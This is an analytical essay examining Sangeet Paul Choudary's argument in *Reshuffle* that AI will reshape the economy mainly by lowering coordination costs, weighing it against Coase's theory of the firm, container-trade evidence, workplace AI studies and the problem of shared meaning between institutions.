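# Sangeet Paul Choudary on AI as a coordination technology

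## Choudary's platform analysis and the three costs of economic activity

Sangeet Paul Choudary is a business strategist who became known for work on digital platforms, companies such as Airbnb and Uber, and now writes largely about artificial intelligence. Choudary's main books are *Platform Scale* (2015), *Platform Revolution* (2016, with the academics Geoffrey Parker and Marshall Van Alstyne) and *Reshuffle* (2025). *Sangeet Paul Choudary*, a profile by Thinkers50, which ranks management thinkers, lists its Strategy Award for 2021 and 2025. Choudary is a senior fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, and has advised the chief executives of more than 40 Fortune 500 companies, according to Dartmouth's biography, *Sangeet Paul Choudary*. The central claim of *Reshuffle* is that AI will change the economy most by making it cheaper for separate people, teams and firms to work together,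 and less by automating their tasks. This claim builds on Choudary's work on platforms and takes part of its vocabulary from a much older question in economics about why firms exist.

### How a platform works

Most firms buy inputs, work on them in a series of steps and sell the result. Van Alstyne, Parker and Choudary (2016), in *Pipelines, Platforms, and the New Rules of Strategy*, call this a pipeline. A platform is a business that lets outside producers and users interact under its rules. Its owner makes little of what is traded, but has the network of people on both sides and the information their dealings produce. The article treats these as the assets that rivals find hard to copy. One company can run both kinds of business. Apple's handset business is a pipeline, while its App Store, where outside developers sell to iPhone owners, is a platform.

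*Platform Revolution* (Parker, Van Alstyne and Choudary, 2016) recounts that Airbnb began in 2007, when two designers in San Francisco who could not afford their rent put up three convention visitors on air mattresses. Hosts today offer their space through a form. They all enter the location, free dates, price and photographs in the same fields, so that software can compare a studio flat with a castle. A traveller enters a city and two dates, and the site removes the rooms that are taken, ranks the rest and shows earlier guests' reviews. When the traveller books, Airbnb keeps a share of the rental fee. After the stay, the guest leaves a rating for later travellers to see.

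Software alone would not get a stranger into someone's spare room, so Airbnb also rates and insures its hosts. Van Alstyne and colleagues count this as governance, which means the platform's owner decides who can join and what they may do there. Chatroulette, a site that paired random people for video chats, had no access rules at first. It grew exponentially until too many of its users were naked men and the others left.

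Every additional host makes Airbnb more useful to travellers, and every additional traveller makes it more useful to hosts. This is a network effect. Older industrial monopolies grew through falling unit costs. When a steelworks with high fixed costs sells more, each ton costs less to make, so it can cut its price and sell more again. On a platform, volume raises the value of each exchange, because a larger pool of users gives better matches and more data for finding them. Both processes tend to leave a market with few firms. By 2016, according to the same article, Alibaba handled over 75% of Chinese e-commerce transactions and Google 94% of mobile search. Network effects can also work in reverse. If passengers too often find no cars on the ride-hailing app Lyft, they stop opening it. Drivers then wait longer between fares and some quit, which leaves even fewer cars for the remaining passengers.

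Van Alstyne and colleagues go further and write that platforms "virtually always win" when they enter a pipeline firm's market. They cite famous winners but don't count the platforms that tried and failed. Their lead example, Apple, also fits the claim poorly, because the profits it took from Nokia and Motorola came largely from selling phones, the part of its business that they class as a pipeline. The App Store surely helped sell the phones, but the example doesn't establish how much. The loop itself is well described, but that doesn't establish how strongly it concentrates a particular market, which depends partly on how similar the interactions are.

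### Where standardisation runs out

According to the 2016 article, network effects are often strongest among interactions of the same type. One more book sale improves the recommendations for other book buyers, but a parcel pickup in one city does little for a person in another city who wants yard work, even if both tasks are arranged through TaskRabbit, a platform for odd jobs. Platforms grew fastest in trades such as room rentals and rides across town, where one transaction is much like the next.

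Parker, Choudary and colleagues did not infer a limit on platforms from this at the time. They wrote that practically any industry with information as an important ingredient was a candidate for platforms, and they took that to include almost every business. Jeff Towson, a consultant who writes on digital strategy, takes a narrower view in a reading of *Reshuffle*. Towson argues that platforms suit only interactions that people can standardise and repeat at scale. Towson calls these "pretty rare exceptions" and considers most business dealings too messy to qualify. The strong wording is Towson's, but the main illustration, a construction project, comes from Choudary's book.

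A large office building needs architects, a construction firm, electricians and plumbers, interior designers, and people to sell or let the space. Each group has its own software, terms, records and order of work. When the architect lowers a ceiling, the electrician has to reroute cables and the interior designer has to choose different lamps. A listing form with fields for price and date cannot convey this change to them in a usable way, and the next building will raise different problems. Research on labour is consistent with Towson's argument. *Platformization of Labor and Society* (2019), a scholarly chapter, names the reduction of users' behaviour to standard tasks as one of five main aspects of the spread of platforms.

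The limit needs qualifying, however. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, handles design and programming jobs that differ from one client to the next. It can do this because the process for finding, paying and rating a freelancer is the same for every job. A platform for the building trades could likewise find a well-rated electrician for Tuesday, but it would not help with the ceiling. Platforms can evidently handle an unusual job, but they are bad at coordinating several people's unusual jobs, which is where Choudary expects AI to matter.

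### Three costs

In CXOTalk's *Why AI Works, But Your Strategy Doesn't*, an interview with the analyst Michael Krigsman, a viewer asked Choudary to explain "coordination cost" more thoroughly. Choudary answered that any economic activity involves three costs, and that lowering each one brings a different kind of gain.

| Cost | What it covers | Gain when it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Making the product | Economies of scale: the firm produces more |
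| Transaction | Dealing with customers, suppliers, distributors and regulators | Exchange through markets, up to a global scale |
| Coordination | Fitting together inputs, outputs, and the work inside the organisation | New forms of organising |

With a faster saw, a window-frame factory makes each frame for less and sells more of them. With an online marketplace, it finds buyers in countries where it has no salesman. If the frames reliably reach the building site in the right size, on the day the wall is ready, the builder can close the joinery workshop that used to correct mistakes, or have whole walls assembled elsewhere and lifted into place. This third change alters who does what, and under whose direction. Choudary lists workflows, the division of labour, decision rights and incentives among the things that shift when coordination costs fall, which is why this third cost matters most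 in his argument about AI.

Choudary's pairing of each cost with a single gain is too simple. Economies of scale are as much a cause of cheap production as a result of it, as the steelworks shows. Cheaper transactions enlarge markets, but they also change how firms organise themselves, an effect that Choudary attributes only to coordination and that the economist Ronald Coase built a theory on.

### Coase's theory of the firm

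In 1931, Coase, aged twenty, travelled to the United States and spent a year visiting Ford and General Motors plants and other businesses to learn why companies kept some activities in-house and contracted out others. Economists of the time could offer him little help. In his Nobel lecture sixty years later, he complained that they sometimes seemed to regard anything outside the pricing system as outside their concern.

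Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why firms exist if prices are already supposed to coordinate production. When timber grows scarce, its price rises, and builders use less of it without anyone telling them to. Inside a firm, however, an employee moves from one job to another because a manager says so. Coase called the market and the firm "alternative methods of co-ordinating production". He argued that firms exist because the market is expensive to use, since the buyer has to find a seller, negotiate and write a contract. Essential Scholars (2023), in a guide to Coase's work, quotes his definition of these costs, "the cost of using the price system", and points out that the 1937 article called them "marketing costs". The name "transaction costs" came later.

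As IMD's *Coase vs. Claude and The Future of the Firm* (2026) paraphrases the theory, a firm grows until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out through the market. Suppose a builder spends 100 a month on finding, contracting and chasing outside electricians, and would spend 120 on managing its own, so it hires outside. If a new technology cuts the first cost to 80 and the second to 70, the builder will employ its own electricians, even though using the market has also become cheaper. If the technology halves both costs, the builder will still hire outside. Whether firms grow or shrink therefore depends on which method gets cheaper faster, not on whether coordination gets cheaper overall.

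Coase and Choudary classify costs differently. Coase treats coordination as the job to be done, either through the market or by management, each with its own cost. Choudary lists coordination as a cost in its own right, alongside transactions. Readers of *Reshuffle* tend to miss this difference. Towson writes that Coase's answer was coordination costs, "also called transaction costs". IMD, reporting a conversation with Choudary, gives the example of a meeting that takes place only because engineering and marketing speak different languages, and says that in Coase's terms this friction is a transaction cost. But by Coase's 1937 definition it is a management cost, because the engineers do not sell anything to the marketers and so no one is using the price system.

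### A late delivery

Transaction costs and coordination costs are better distinguished by the kind of effort involved than by whether the work crosses the edge of the firm. Transaction costs come from finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Coordination costs come from making separate activities, inputs and decisions fit together, within a firm or between firms. Choudary's interview with CXOTalk suggests a dividing line at the edge of the firm, since he puts dealings with suppliers under transactions and speaks of coordinating the work inside the organisation. That line cannot hold, because his example of lower coordination costs in the same answer is the shipping container, which had its main effect on supply chains between firms.

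When a building contractor's window frames are going to arrive three weeks late, the delay creates both transaction and coordination costs. The transaction costs are rereading the contract for a penalty clause, arguing with the supplier over the sum and calling two other factories for quotes. The coordination costs are putting off the plasterers, cancelling a crane and asking the electricians to start on another floor. One can sort most of these costs by asking whether the effort would remain if the contractor owned the window factory. Someone would still have to put off the plasterers, but there would be no penalty to claim.

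In *Where do transactions come from?*, Baldwin (2007) gives the distinction a firmer basis by describing production as a network of tasks, with material, energy and information passing between them. A transaction is a transfer that both sides have agreed on and that one side pays for. It takes work to define what is being transferred, count it and pay for it, and many transfers are never handled this way. The sale of the frames is a transaction, while the message to the contractor's own plasterers is only a transfer. Baldwin adds that the work of defining, counting and paying is generally cheap at the boundaries between modules, which are the network's "thin crossing points". A catalogue window for a standard opening is sold at such a point, but a made-to-measure frame, with drawings going back and forth for a month, is not. The two costs rise together for the made-to-measure frame because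 the more the parties have to tell each other, the harder it is to write down what one is buying from the other.

When the contractor phones the supplier to ask when the frames will really come, the cost of the call can't be divided between the two headings. The contractor needs the date both to reschedule the plasterers and to decide whether to claim the penalty or switch to another factory. The supplier knows this and has a reason not to be fully candid. Ownership also makes the test less clear, because a contractor who owned the factory could order it to make these frames first and would then have less rescheduling to do.

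The distinction between transaction and coordination costs is good enough for sorting activities, though poor for adding up totals, and the sorting affects the claim about AI. IMD describes AI as collapsing coordination costs because an agent (a program that carries out a series of steps by itself) can draft a contract, source a supplier, negotiate terms and monitor delivery. The first three are transaction costs, and the fourth is partly one. If AI mostly saves effort of that kind, Choudary's scheme implies more buying and selling through markets, which is roughly what platforms already brought. The prediction of new forms of organising holds only if AI is good at coordination, such as the contractor's work with the plasterers and the crane.

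## Why Choudary puts coordination ahead of automation

Choudary's case rests on three premises. The first is that past technologies had their largest effects by reorganising economic activity, more than by speeding up existing tasks. The second is that AI substantially lowers coordination costs, and the third is that this will matter more than the fall in the cost of the tasks themselves. Choudary doesn't set the argument out in this form, but all three claims appear in the interviews and the newsletter. They need different evidence because the first is about history, the second is about what AI does now, and the third is a forecast.

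### The shipping container

Choudary opens *Reshuffle* with the shipping container. Until the 1950s, dockers loaded ships by hand, a barrel, sack or crate at a time. In 1956 Malcom McLean, an American trucking entrepreneur, sent 58 metal boxes from Port Newark to Houston on a converted tanker. As Choudary tells it in the interview with CXOTalk, cranes first replaced dockers and made ports faster, as people expected. Then trucks, trains and ships adopted a common standard for the box, so a shipment could travel from factory to customer without being unpacked, and freight became reliable. Manufacturers had made their own components or kept their suppliers nearby because they could not count on deliveries. Once they could, they bought from suppliers anywhere in the world. Choudary attributes most of the jobs gained and lost to these global supply chains, which he also links to the decline of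 the Rust Belt, the old heavy-manufacturing region around the Great Lakes.

*Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) provides good evidence from Britain and Europe that ports became faster and freight improved. Dock labour handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons five years later. The journey between Europe and Australia fell from 70 days to 34. International agreement on the size and strength of containers came in 1964 and 1965, and container services across the Atlantic began in 1966.

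These two steps are harder to separate than Choudary's account suggests. One estimate from before the container age put port costs at 49% of the price of moving a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France, and the ocean crossing at only 24%. The cranes therefore took over the most expensive part of the journey. Automating that work was a large gain by itself, and it probably accounted for a good part of the later reliability too.

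To estimate the effect of containers on trade, Bernhofen and colleagues looked at when both countries in a trading pair had container facilities between 1962 and 1990. Containers were associated with a rise in trade of about 1,240% after fifteen years among 22 industrialised countries, and 900% across all 157 countries in the data. By the same method, the estimated effect of a free-trade agreement is 68%. But countries chose when to build container ports, and some may have built them because their trade was already growing. In the full sample, trade was already growing faster before containers arrived, and the economists warn against reading these figures as cause and effect.

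They consider a second comparison more convincing. Among pairs of countries that had both adopted containers, they compared goods that fit into the boxes with goods that did not, such as heavy machinery. Trade in the goods that fit grew by an extra 17.4% between industrialised countries and 14.1% worldwide. A general boom between two countries should raise both kinds of trade, so it can't easily explain the gap. But these estimates probably understate the full effect, because better ports and railways also helped goods shipped outside containers.

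The container evidently raised trade, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. Neither set of estimates isolates the reorganisation of manufacturing, the step Choudary cares about most, because trade totals include finished shirts as well as gearboxes made for another country's cars. Bernhofen and colleagues consider their findings compatible with research that attributes trade growth to the splitting of production across borders. They also name information technology and just-in-time manufacturing, in which parts arrive shortly before the factory needs them, as a second major cause of global supply chains.

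### The Rust Belt and the limits of analogy

The Rust Belt is the weakest part of the story. The region's share of American manufacturing jobs fell from 51% in 1950 to 33% in 2000. To explain the decline, Alder, Lagakos and Ohanian (2023), in *Labor Market Conflict and the Decline of the Rust Belt*, built a model of the economy, fitted it to data on strikes, wages and imports, and ran it with one cause at a time. Conflict between workers and employers accounted for about half the decline, and foreign competition alone for about 5%.

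In the model, strikes and high wage demands reduce investment, which slows productivity growth, and jobs move to other parts of the United States. Between 1958 and 1977, the average manufacturing industry in the Rust Belt had a major work stoppage in 19% of years, compared with less than 3% elsewhere in the country. The timing also fits poorly with Choudary's account, because imports have almost no effect on jobs in the model until the mid-1970s, and most of their effect comes after the bulk of the decline.

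Cheaper freight may still have played a role. Alder and colleagues measure the region's share of American jobs, so their figures would not show jobs lost to global supply chains if every region lost them in the same proportion. Nearly half of the decline also remains unexplained, and better transport within the United States might explain some of it, because it let factories locate farther from their customers. But the region lost ground mostly to other American states, so it is a poor example of what global supply chains can do.

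Even a flawless container story would prove only that a technology can have its largest effects far from the task it was meant to speed up, not how often this happens. Choudary gives more cases in a newsletter essay, *You think you are AI-first, but you probably aren't*. The retailer Kmart used barcodes to shorten checkout queues, while Walmart used the sales data from them to reorganise its deliveries and gain power over its suppliers. The telegraph let railway companies direct trains across hundreds of miles, and they became the first large corporations with regional divisions and professional managers. These cases illustrate his point well, but he chose them knowing how they ended. A fair test would also include technologies that made one job quicker and changed little else, and the essay has none.

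Electricity, another of Choudary's examples, only partly supports his argument. Steam-driven factories arranged their machines around one central drive shaft. Many owners installed electric motors without changing the layout, and the larger change came when factories rearranged their production lines. This is a clear case of reorganisation, but its cause was a better way of powering machines, which is a production technology. Better ways of doing tasks can cause reorganisation, as can better coordination, so a history of reorganisations is not by itself evidence for putting coordination ahead of automation.

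### AI and shared work

The claim that AI lowers coordination costs is easier to examine, because researchers can observe people at work. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) followed 7,137 workers at 66 large firms for six months. A randomly chosen half received Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Microsoft supplied data from the software on how the workers spent their time. It also sells Copilot and employs three of the four researchers.

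| | Average before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | 1.3 fewer | 3.6 fewer |
| Video meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Time to finish a document with several authors, days | 12 | 1.7 fewer | 3 fewer |

Regular users, who opened Copilot in at least half the weeks, spent 31% less time on email and answered about as many conversations as before. Meetings stayed the same length, even though workers used Copilot more in meetings than anywhere else. One explanation is that people bring more work to meetings when meetings improve. A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), suggests that people may hold more brainstorming sessions once software takes the notes.

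Dillon and colleagues think it more likely that meetings are harder to change because shortening one requires the others' agreement, while anyone can reorganise an inbox alone. The types of meeting also hardly changed, which suggests that people weren't filling the saved time with new kinds of meeting. The median participant had only one close colleague with the tool. The half of workers with more such colleagues showed no clear difference, but even in that half, only 37% of close colleagues had the tool on average.

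These results give some support to both Choudary and a sceptic. People write much of their email to coordinate their work, so a saving of nearly a third is substantial. The result for shared documents also supports Choudary, particularly as documents with a single author were finished no faster. Yet six months of easier coordination produced no visible change in who did what. Six months may be too short for such a change, and the assistant of 2023 and 2024 mostly drafted and summarised on request, while today's agents can carry out jobs with many steps.

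Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, studied teamwork more directly at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In the published version of the study, 791 professionals spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Independent evaluators found that individuals with AI matched the quality of pairs without it. Research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced proposals with it.

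This is weaker support for Choudary than it looks. Bringing such departments together is a standard reason for meetings, but here the AI let one person do without the other. That is closer to automating the colleague's contribution than to helping two people fit their work together with less effort. The difference hardly matters for an early product idea. It matters more on a building site, where an architect with AI might foresee the electrician's objection to a lower ceiling, but someone still has to reroute the cables and agree on a day to do it.

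### The person between the agents

By 2026 many people were working with several AI agents at once, and some had begun to complain about having to coordinate them. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, the software developer Groth (2026) describes days with one agent fixing a bug, another building a feature, a third working on the website and a fourth on marketing. Groth was "the only connection between them". He copied bug reports from one conversation into another and tried to remember which agent was changing which part of the code, so that their work wouldn't overlap. Each agent reduced the work a task took but added to the coordination Groth had to do.

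AI then took over part of this work. From late August, Groth had one agent per project create the others, hand out jobs and report back. In two weeks the agents made more changes to one of his programs than he had made in five years, but he still describes himself as the bottleneck. The same thing happens in larger organisations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Agents waiting for a person caused 80% of delays in Claude sessions there, and the median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

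Agents have also had trouble coordinating with each other. In January, *CooperBench* (Khatua et al., 2026) found that two coding agents working together succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of a single agent given the same work. They ignored each other's plans, broke their own promises or failed to pass on what the other needed. The test used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, so the 25% figure is out of date. But the problem has persisted to some extent, as *AECP* (2026), an October paper on communication between coding agents, still starts from these failures.

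All of this is consistent with the claim that AI reduces the effort of coordination. If each handover takes half the effort but there are four times as many handovers, the total effort doubles. Similarly, cheaper freight handling led people to ship far more. Choudary can also reply that firms brought the problem on themselves. He argues that when marketing uses AI to speed up and sales does not, the two fall out of step, and the business as a whole may slow down. That reply is plausible, but it means that AI is currently increasing the need for coordination while also making it easier. The experiments support the claim that AI makes it easier to read, summarise and pass on information, but they give much less support for the claim that it makes it easier to reach decisions that several people have to accept.

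### Cheaper tasks against cheaper coordination

As AI advances, it becomes harder to compare its effects on coordination and automation, which Choudary must do to rank coordination first. He told CXOTalk that AI was "massively underutilized" even with its existing abilities, because firms were using it to speed up what they already did. In his view, the debate about whether AI is intelligent enough distracts from this, since even a shipping container, which has no intelligence, can improve coordination.

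In 2026, more intelligence proved very valuable. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. The same month, OpenAI released manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. These results did not require mathematics departments to reorganise. The analogy between AI and the shipping container does not account for such gains, because a container does not get better at making the goods inside it.

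Suppose that designing a building costs 100, of which 60 goes on tasks such as drawings and calculations and 40 on keeping the specialists in step. If AI cuts the cost of the tasks by 90% and the cost of coordination by half, automation saves 54 and cheaper coordination saves 20. Coordination then makes up 20 of the remaining 26, so most of any further saving has to come from there. The better AI gets at the tasks, the stronger the case that coordination will be the main constraint, but the weaker the case that cheaper coordination will have been the main gain. Choudary's arguments move between these two claims. In his newsletter, *Platforms, AI, and the Economics of BigTech*, he asked in May 2026 what work should look like "now that producing work is no longer a constraint", which assumes a huge fall in task costs.

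The CXOTalk interview has the same ambiguity. When Choudary applies the container story to AI, he says the cost of knowledge work collapses, and his example is translating a document. Translation can help two firms work together, but it is also a task that people used to pay a translator to do. If cheap translation leads a company to reorganise, then automation caused the reorganisation, and Choudary would be right about the size of the change but wrong to contrast it with automation.

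*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, partly supports Choudary. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic system still has to decide who may order the tests and who answers for a mistake. This fits Choudary's complaint that firms underuse what they have. But the argument is about speed, and slow organisations hold back both automation and new forms of coordination. It also doesn't follow that AI will help organisations change faster.

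### Gains from systems that do not exist yet

A viewer of the CXOTalk interview asked whether any studies had compared the gain from making existing tasks more efficient with the gain from new capabilities. Choudary conceded that the second gain is "very hard to measure". A company can time an existing task with and without AI, but it can't time the tasks and workflows of a new system because nobody has identified them yet. He expected studies to produce trends and signals at best, and advised companies to place bets and learn from the results.

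The history of the shipping container supports Choudary's view. In the late 1950s the Harvard economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories by letting them ship to the South more cheaply. As Bernhofen and colleagues recount, Chinitz did not consider that cheap freight could also destroy much of the country's manufacturing, and studies throughout the 1960s projected existing trade patterns forward. These forecasts were based on visible tasks and missed the container's main effect. But Choudary can foresee the systems that AI will make possible no better than Chinitz could foresee global supply chains.

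The concession leaves the ranking of coordination above automation close to untestable for now, because only one side of the comparison has numbers. It also lets Choudary reconcile either outcome with his thesis, since he can say that a company that gains little from AI only automated its old workflow, and credit large gains to a redesign. The claim becomes testable only if he says beforehand what a redesigned company looks like and how long the gains should take.

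Some of it could be checked before the new systems are complete. Researchers could run an experiment like the Copilot study but give AI to whole firms instead of scattered employees. They could then follow the firms for several years and record whether they hold fewer meetings, buy more of their components from other firms or move decisions to different people. Comparing firms that redesigned their work with firms that only automated it would be less reliable, because well-run firms are more likely to redesign. In either case, researchers would still have to find out whether a firm reorganised because coordination had become cheaper or because the tasks themselves had become cheaper.

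## Coordinating without agreeing on standards first

The workers in the Copilot study already shared an email system and a file format with their colleagues. Choudary's boldest claim is that parties who share neither can use AI to fit their work together without first agreeing on a standard (any format, measure or procedure). He calls this "coordination without consensus".

### Agreement, power and translation

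In The OSVerse's *AI and our System Reshuffle (Ep. 282)*, a September 2025 podcast interview with the investor Jim O'Shaughnessy, Choudary describes two older ways of getting independent parties to coordinate. They can agree on a standard, as shipping lines, railways and truckers did with the container, or one party can be strong enough to impose its rules on the others, as Facebook and Apple were. According to a reader's review of *Reshuffle*, barcodes are an example of the second way, because Walmart had the power to demand them from its suppliers. But the two ways often mix, and a committee of American grocery companies had already agreed on the barcode's design in 1973.

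Choudary thinks both ways fail in an industry like construction. Several firms have some market power there, so none can dictate to the rest. They agree on a few basic data standards but go no further, because each wants to protect the part of the business it profits from. In a later conversation, The OSVerse's *How AI Will Reshape the Knowledge Economy (Ep. 323)*, he says that translating between two fields used to require a custom link between their software, or an intermediary that paid for the translation and then recovered the money from everyone. An AI model trained on material from all these fields can translate between them far more cheaply.

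Choudary (2025), in *The 'bento box' guide to the Reshuffle of professional services*, writes that parties need not "align on standards before they start speaking the same language". They still have to agree to work together, hand over their files and act on what the model returns, but the companies that make their software don't have to agree to anything. Choudary points to start-ups that take in the files construction firms already produce with AutoCAD, a drawing program, and Procore, which manages building projects.

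### A ceiling on the third floor

On a building project, Choudary would feed the design models, marked-up PDFs and current schedule into one system that interprets them all. The following invented example shows what such a system would have to do.

The architect of an office building issues a new drawing that lowers a corridor ceiling from 2.7 metres to 2.5. The electrician has emailed the contractor that the outlets for the wall lights "outside 314" will go in at 2.6 metres on Thursday. The contractor has scheduled plasterers to close the walls of "Level 3 East" the following Monday. A photo from the site shows one outlet already in place.

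The model extracts a place and a height or date from each item. It matches "outside 314", "Level 3 East" and the corridor on the drawing as the same place, partly by using the floor plan to see which corridor room 314 opens onto. No document uses all three names. The model then compares the heights and finds that the lights would be hidden above the new ceiling. It texts the electrician the new height, comments beside the finished outlet on the architect's drawing, and warns the contractor in the schedule that the plastering may slip. Nobody has changed software or agreed on a name for the corridor.

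A common standard would have helped most with matching names, since a shared numbering of rooms makes it trivial. A mistake in matching also does the most damage, because if the model picks the wrong corridor, everything it sends out afterwards will be wrong, even though it looks sensible.

Parts of this already work. *After the Platform*, from the trade newsletter Construction Briefs, describes giving AI a building model, a specification, a video of a site walk and an email thread, and getting back a list of outstanding work for the site superintendent or a 90-second video for the owner. It names Google's NotebookLM as a product that does this. But a summary for one reader is easier to produce than a shared account of the project that several firms will act on.

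The industry has also been slow to adopt AI. Activant Capital's *The Blueprint for a Smarter Future* cites a 2025 survey by RICS, the surveyors' professional body, in which about 45% of respondents said their organisations used no AI and 34% were only in early pilots, leaving about a fifth whose organisations had gone further. *Why software didn't "eat" AEC*, an essay by the investor Foundamental, puts observed use in architecture and engineering close to zero. Use has probably grown since the survey, but at the level it found, few projects are likely to have had several firms coordinating through AI.

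### Forty-five translators

Suppose ten firms on a project use ten different formats. If each pair of firms needs its own two-way translator, the project needs 45 translators. With a common standard, it needs ten mappings, one for each firm. With a model that reads all ten formats, it needs one system. An eleventh firm would require ten more translators in the first case and one more mapping in the second, but nothing new in the third if the model can already read its files.

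Ten mappings are not much work, but this count leaves out the difficulty that matters most to Choudary, which is getting ten firms to agree on the standard. It also leaves out reliability. A mapping written in code treats the same file the same way every time, so the firms can test it and then rely on it, whereas a model may read a drawing correctly one day and misread it the next.

Small error rates compound across hand-offs. If each hand-off is 98% accurate and errors are independent, a chain of five is entirely correct about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). On a project with 200 such chains a week, about 19 would contain an error. To get 99% of the chains right, each hand-off would have to be about 99.8% accurate, which means catching nine in ten errors. People could do that checking, but the project would still be paying for much of the coordination that AI was supposed to make cheaper.

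The calculation underestimates the reliability of a well-designed system, which can go back to the architect's drawing each time instead of passing information down a line. Only two steps can then fail, the reading of the drawing and the message to the electrician. If each succeeds 98% of the time, both succeed about 96% of the time.

Errors from a single model are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misreads a symbol will probably misread it again at the next hand-off. If all five hand-offs always failed together, the chain would be right 98% of the time instead of 90%. But the errors would be harder to find, because every party would receive the same wrong height and no two documents would conflict.

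### Format, meaning, interests and liability

Even a perfect translation settles only some of what the parties to a project disagree about.

| What they disagree about | Example on the building site | Does translation settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The height is in a drawing for one firm and in an email for another | Usually |
| Meaning | "Done" means installed to the electrician and inspected to the contractor | Only if the documents show what each firm means |
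| Interests | Who pays to move the outlet | No |
| Liability | Who answers for a misread drawing | No |

Format fits the claim best, but there are exceptions. Workbench's *Integration, Not Output* describes a construction company whose engineers used AI to build cheaper replacements for several commercial platforms, including Procore. They could not replace Oracle's Primavera P6, a scheduling program, because building owners require schedules in its proprietary format by contract. That requirement applies even if an AI model can read schedules in any format.

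Once everyone knows that the outlet is too high, somebody has to pay to move it. A shared picture can shorten the argument over who pays by showing who sent which drawing when. It can also give the parties a reason to share less. If the electrician's email says the crew was two people short that week, the contractor can use it in a dispute about delays, and the electrician's next email will be less candid. In the summary of a September 2025 essay, Choudary warns that inferences hidden in ordinary data can "become tools of governance and exclusion".

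Other uses of AI might help with conflicting interests. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI systems that could negotiate complicated bargains, and secure ones that could let parties use sensitive information without disclosing it widely. The new schedule could then account for the electrician's staff shortage without the contractor reading about it. These proposals go well beyond translation. The parties would still need to agree on rules first, if not on formats, because they would have to decide which system to trust and what it may reveal.

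### Must institutions agree on meaning first?

The most direct objection to Choudary's claim is about meaning. Srivastava (2026), in *Before AI Can Coordinate Institutions, Institutions Must Agree on Meaning*, writes about public institutions, which each build their own definitions into laws, forms and software. A link between two databases can carry a field called "owner" without determining whether that means the person with legal title, the occupier, the beneficial owner or whoever pays the tax.

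Until now, officials have sorted this out by phoning each other, analysts by reconciling spreadsheets and case workers by dealing with the exceptions. Srivastava calls these people the "semantic middleware" of institutions. AI can process far more records than they could check. Srivastava argues that if the records mean different things, AI spreads the inconsistency instead of removing it, and can reason without error from three records to a wrong conclusion.

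Srivastava's remedy is a shared core vocabulary that institutions can revise through an agreed process. It would also cover who attested a claim, under what authority and from what date. Institutions would keep their own policies, so a bank and a welfare agency could agree on what "income" means and still apply different rules to it.

The best reply from Choudary's position starts with the officials on the phone, who coordinated for decades without a shared vocabulary by learning what the other office meant. Much of what they learned is also in statutes, guidance notes and old case files, unstructured material that models can read. A model can also keep the offices' definitions separate, listing one person as holding the title and another as paying the tax, with the source for each. According to the review of *Reshuffle*, Choudary argues that translation creates value immediately, which draws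 in more parties and lets a consensus develop later through use.

This reply is convincing where somebody has written the meaning down and mistakes are easy to correct, but it fails where nobody has decided what a word should mean. Suppose a city offers flood relief to households with an income below 35,000 and doesn't define income. The tax office records one applicant's income as 26,000, while the welfare agency records 40,000 because it includes her partner's earnings. A model can explain both figures but can't determine whether she qualifies until an official with the authority to do so decides what counts as income.

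Srivastava and Choudary both expect common terms to evolve, and they differ mainly on what has to come first. Choudary sometimes leans towards Srivastava's view in his writing. In an October 2025 essay, Choudary compares AI agents to the railways, which could not run safely until towns gave up their local solar time for standard time zones. He argues that the central question about agents is which rules, policies and standards they coordinate under.

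That is hard to reconcile with coordination without consensus, unless two kinds of standard are involved. The essay is mostly about rules of conduct, such as how much autonomy an agent has, when it must refer a decision to a person and who is accountable for the result. AI may well reduce the need to agree on file formats but increase the need to agree on who may decide what.

### Guardrails, incumbents and insurers

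In the 2025 interview, O'Shaughnessy asked Choudary what would happen if formal guardrails, particularly European Union law, got in the way. Choudary conceded that coordination without consensus "needs to be regulated in some way", according to the OSVerse transcript, but said he would point out to regulators that such coordination helps small firms compete with large ones. He also saw European industry pressing for lighter rules because it was tired of lagging behind the United States and China.

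Both points are about how strict the rules will be, and neither explains how the system would work under strict ones. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve every change to a building, AI could still read the drawings and match the names, but each change would wait for the engineer. Choudary recognises this effect in the later OSVerse interview, where he says that auditors and tax consultants can keep their value even if AI does the work, because regulation protects their right of final sign-off.

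He also expects incumbents to resist. He predicts that lawsuits will move from court to court while well-funded parties settle privately, as Qualcomm and the makers of mobile phones did. But he thinks newcomers can win if incumbents can't copy the newcomers' design without hurting their own profits. Blockbuster served each town from local stock, while Netflix used national data to meet local demand from a national supply of DVDs. He thinks Autodesk, which makes AutoCAD, has a similar problem. It makes money by tying more tools into its own ecosystem, while a newcomer can let customers use whatever tools they like.

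The comparison with Netflix is incomplete because Netflix needed nothing from Blockbuster, whereas a start-up that translates Autodesk files needs to be able to read them every day. The start-up doesn't need Autodesk to agree to a standard, but Autodesk could still change the format, charge for access or restrict it in the licence.

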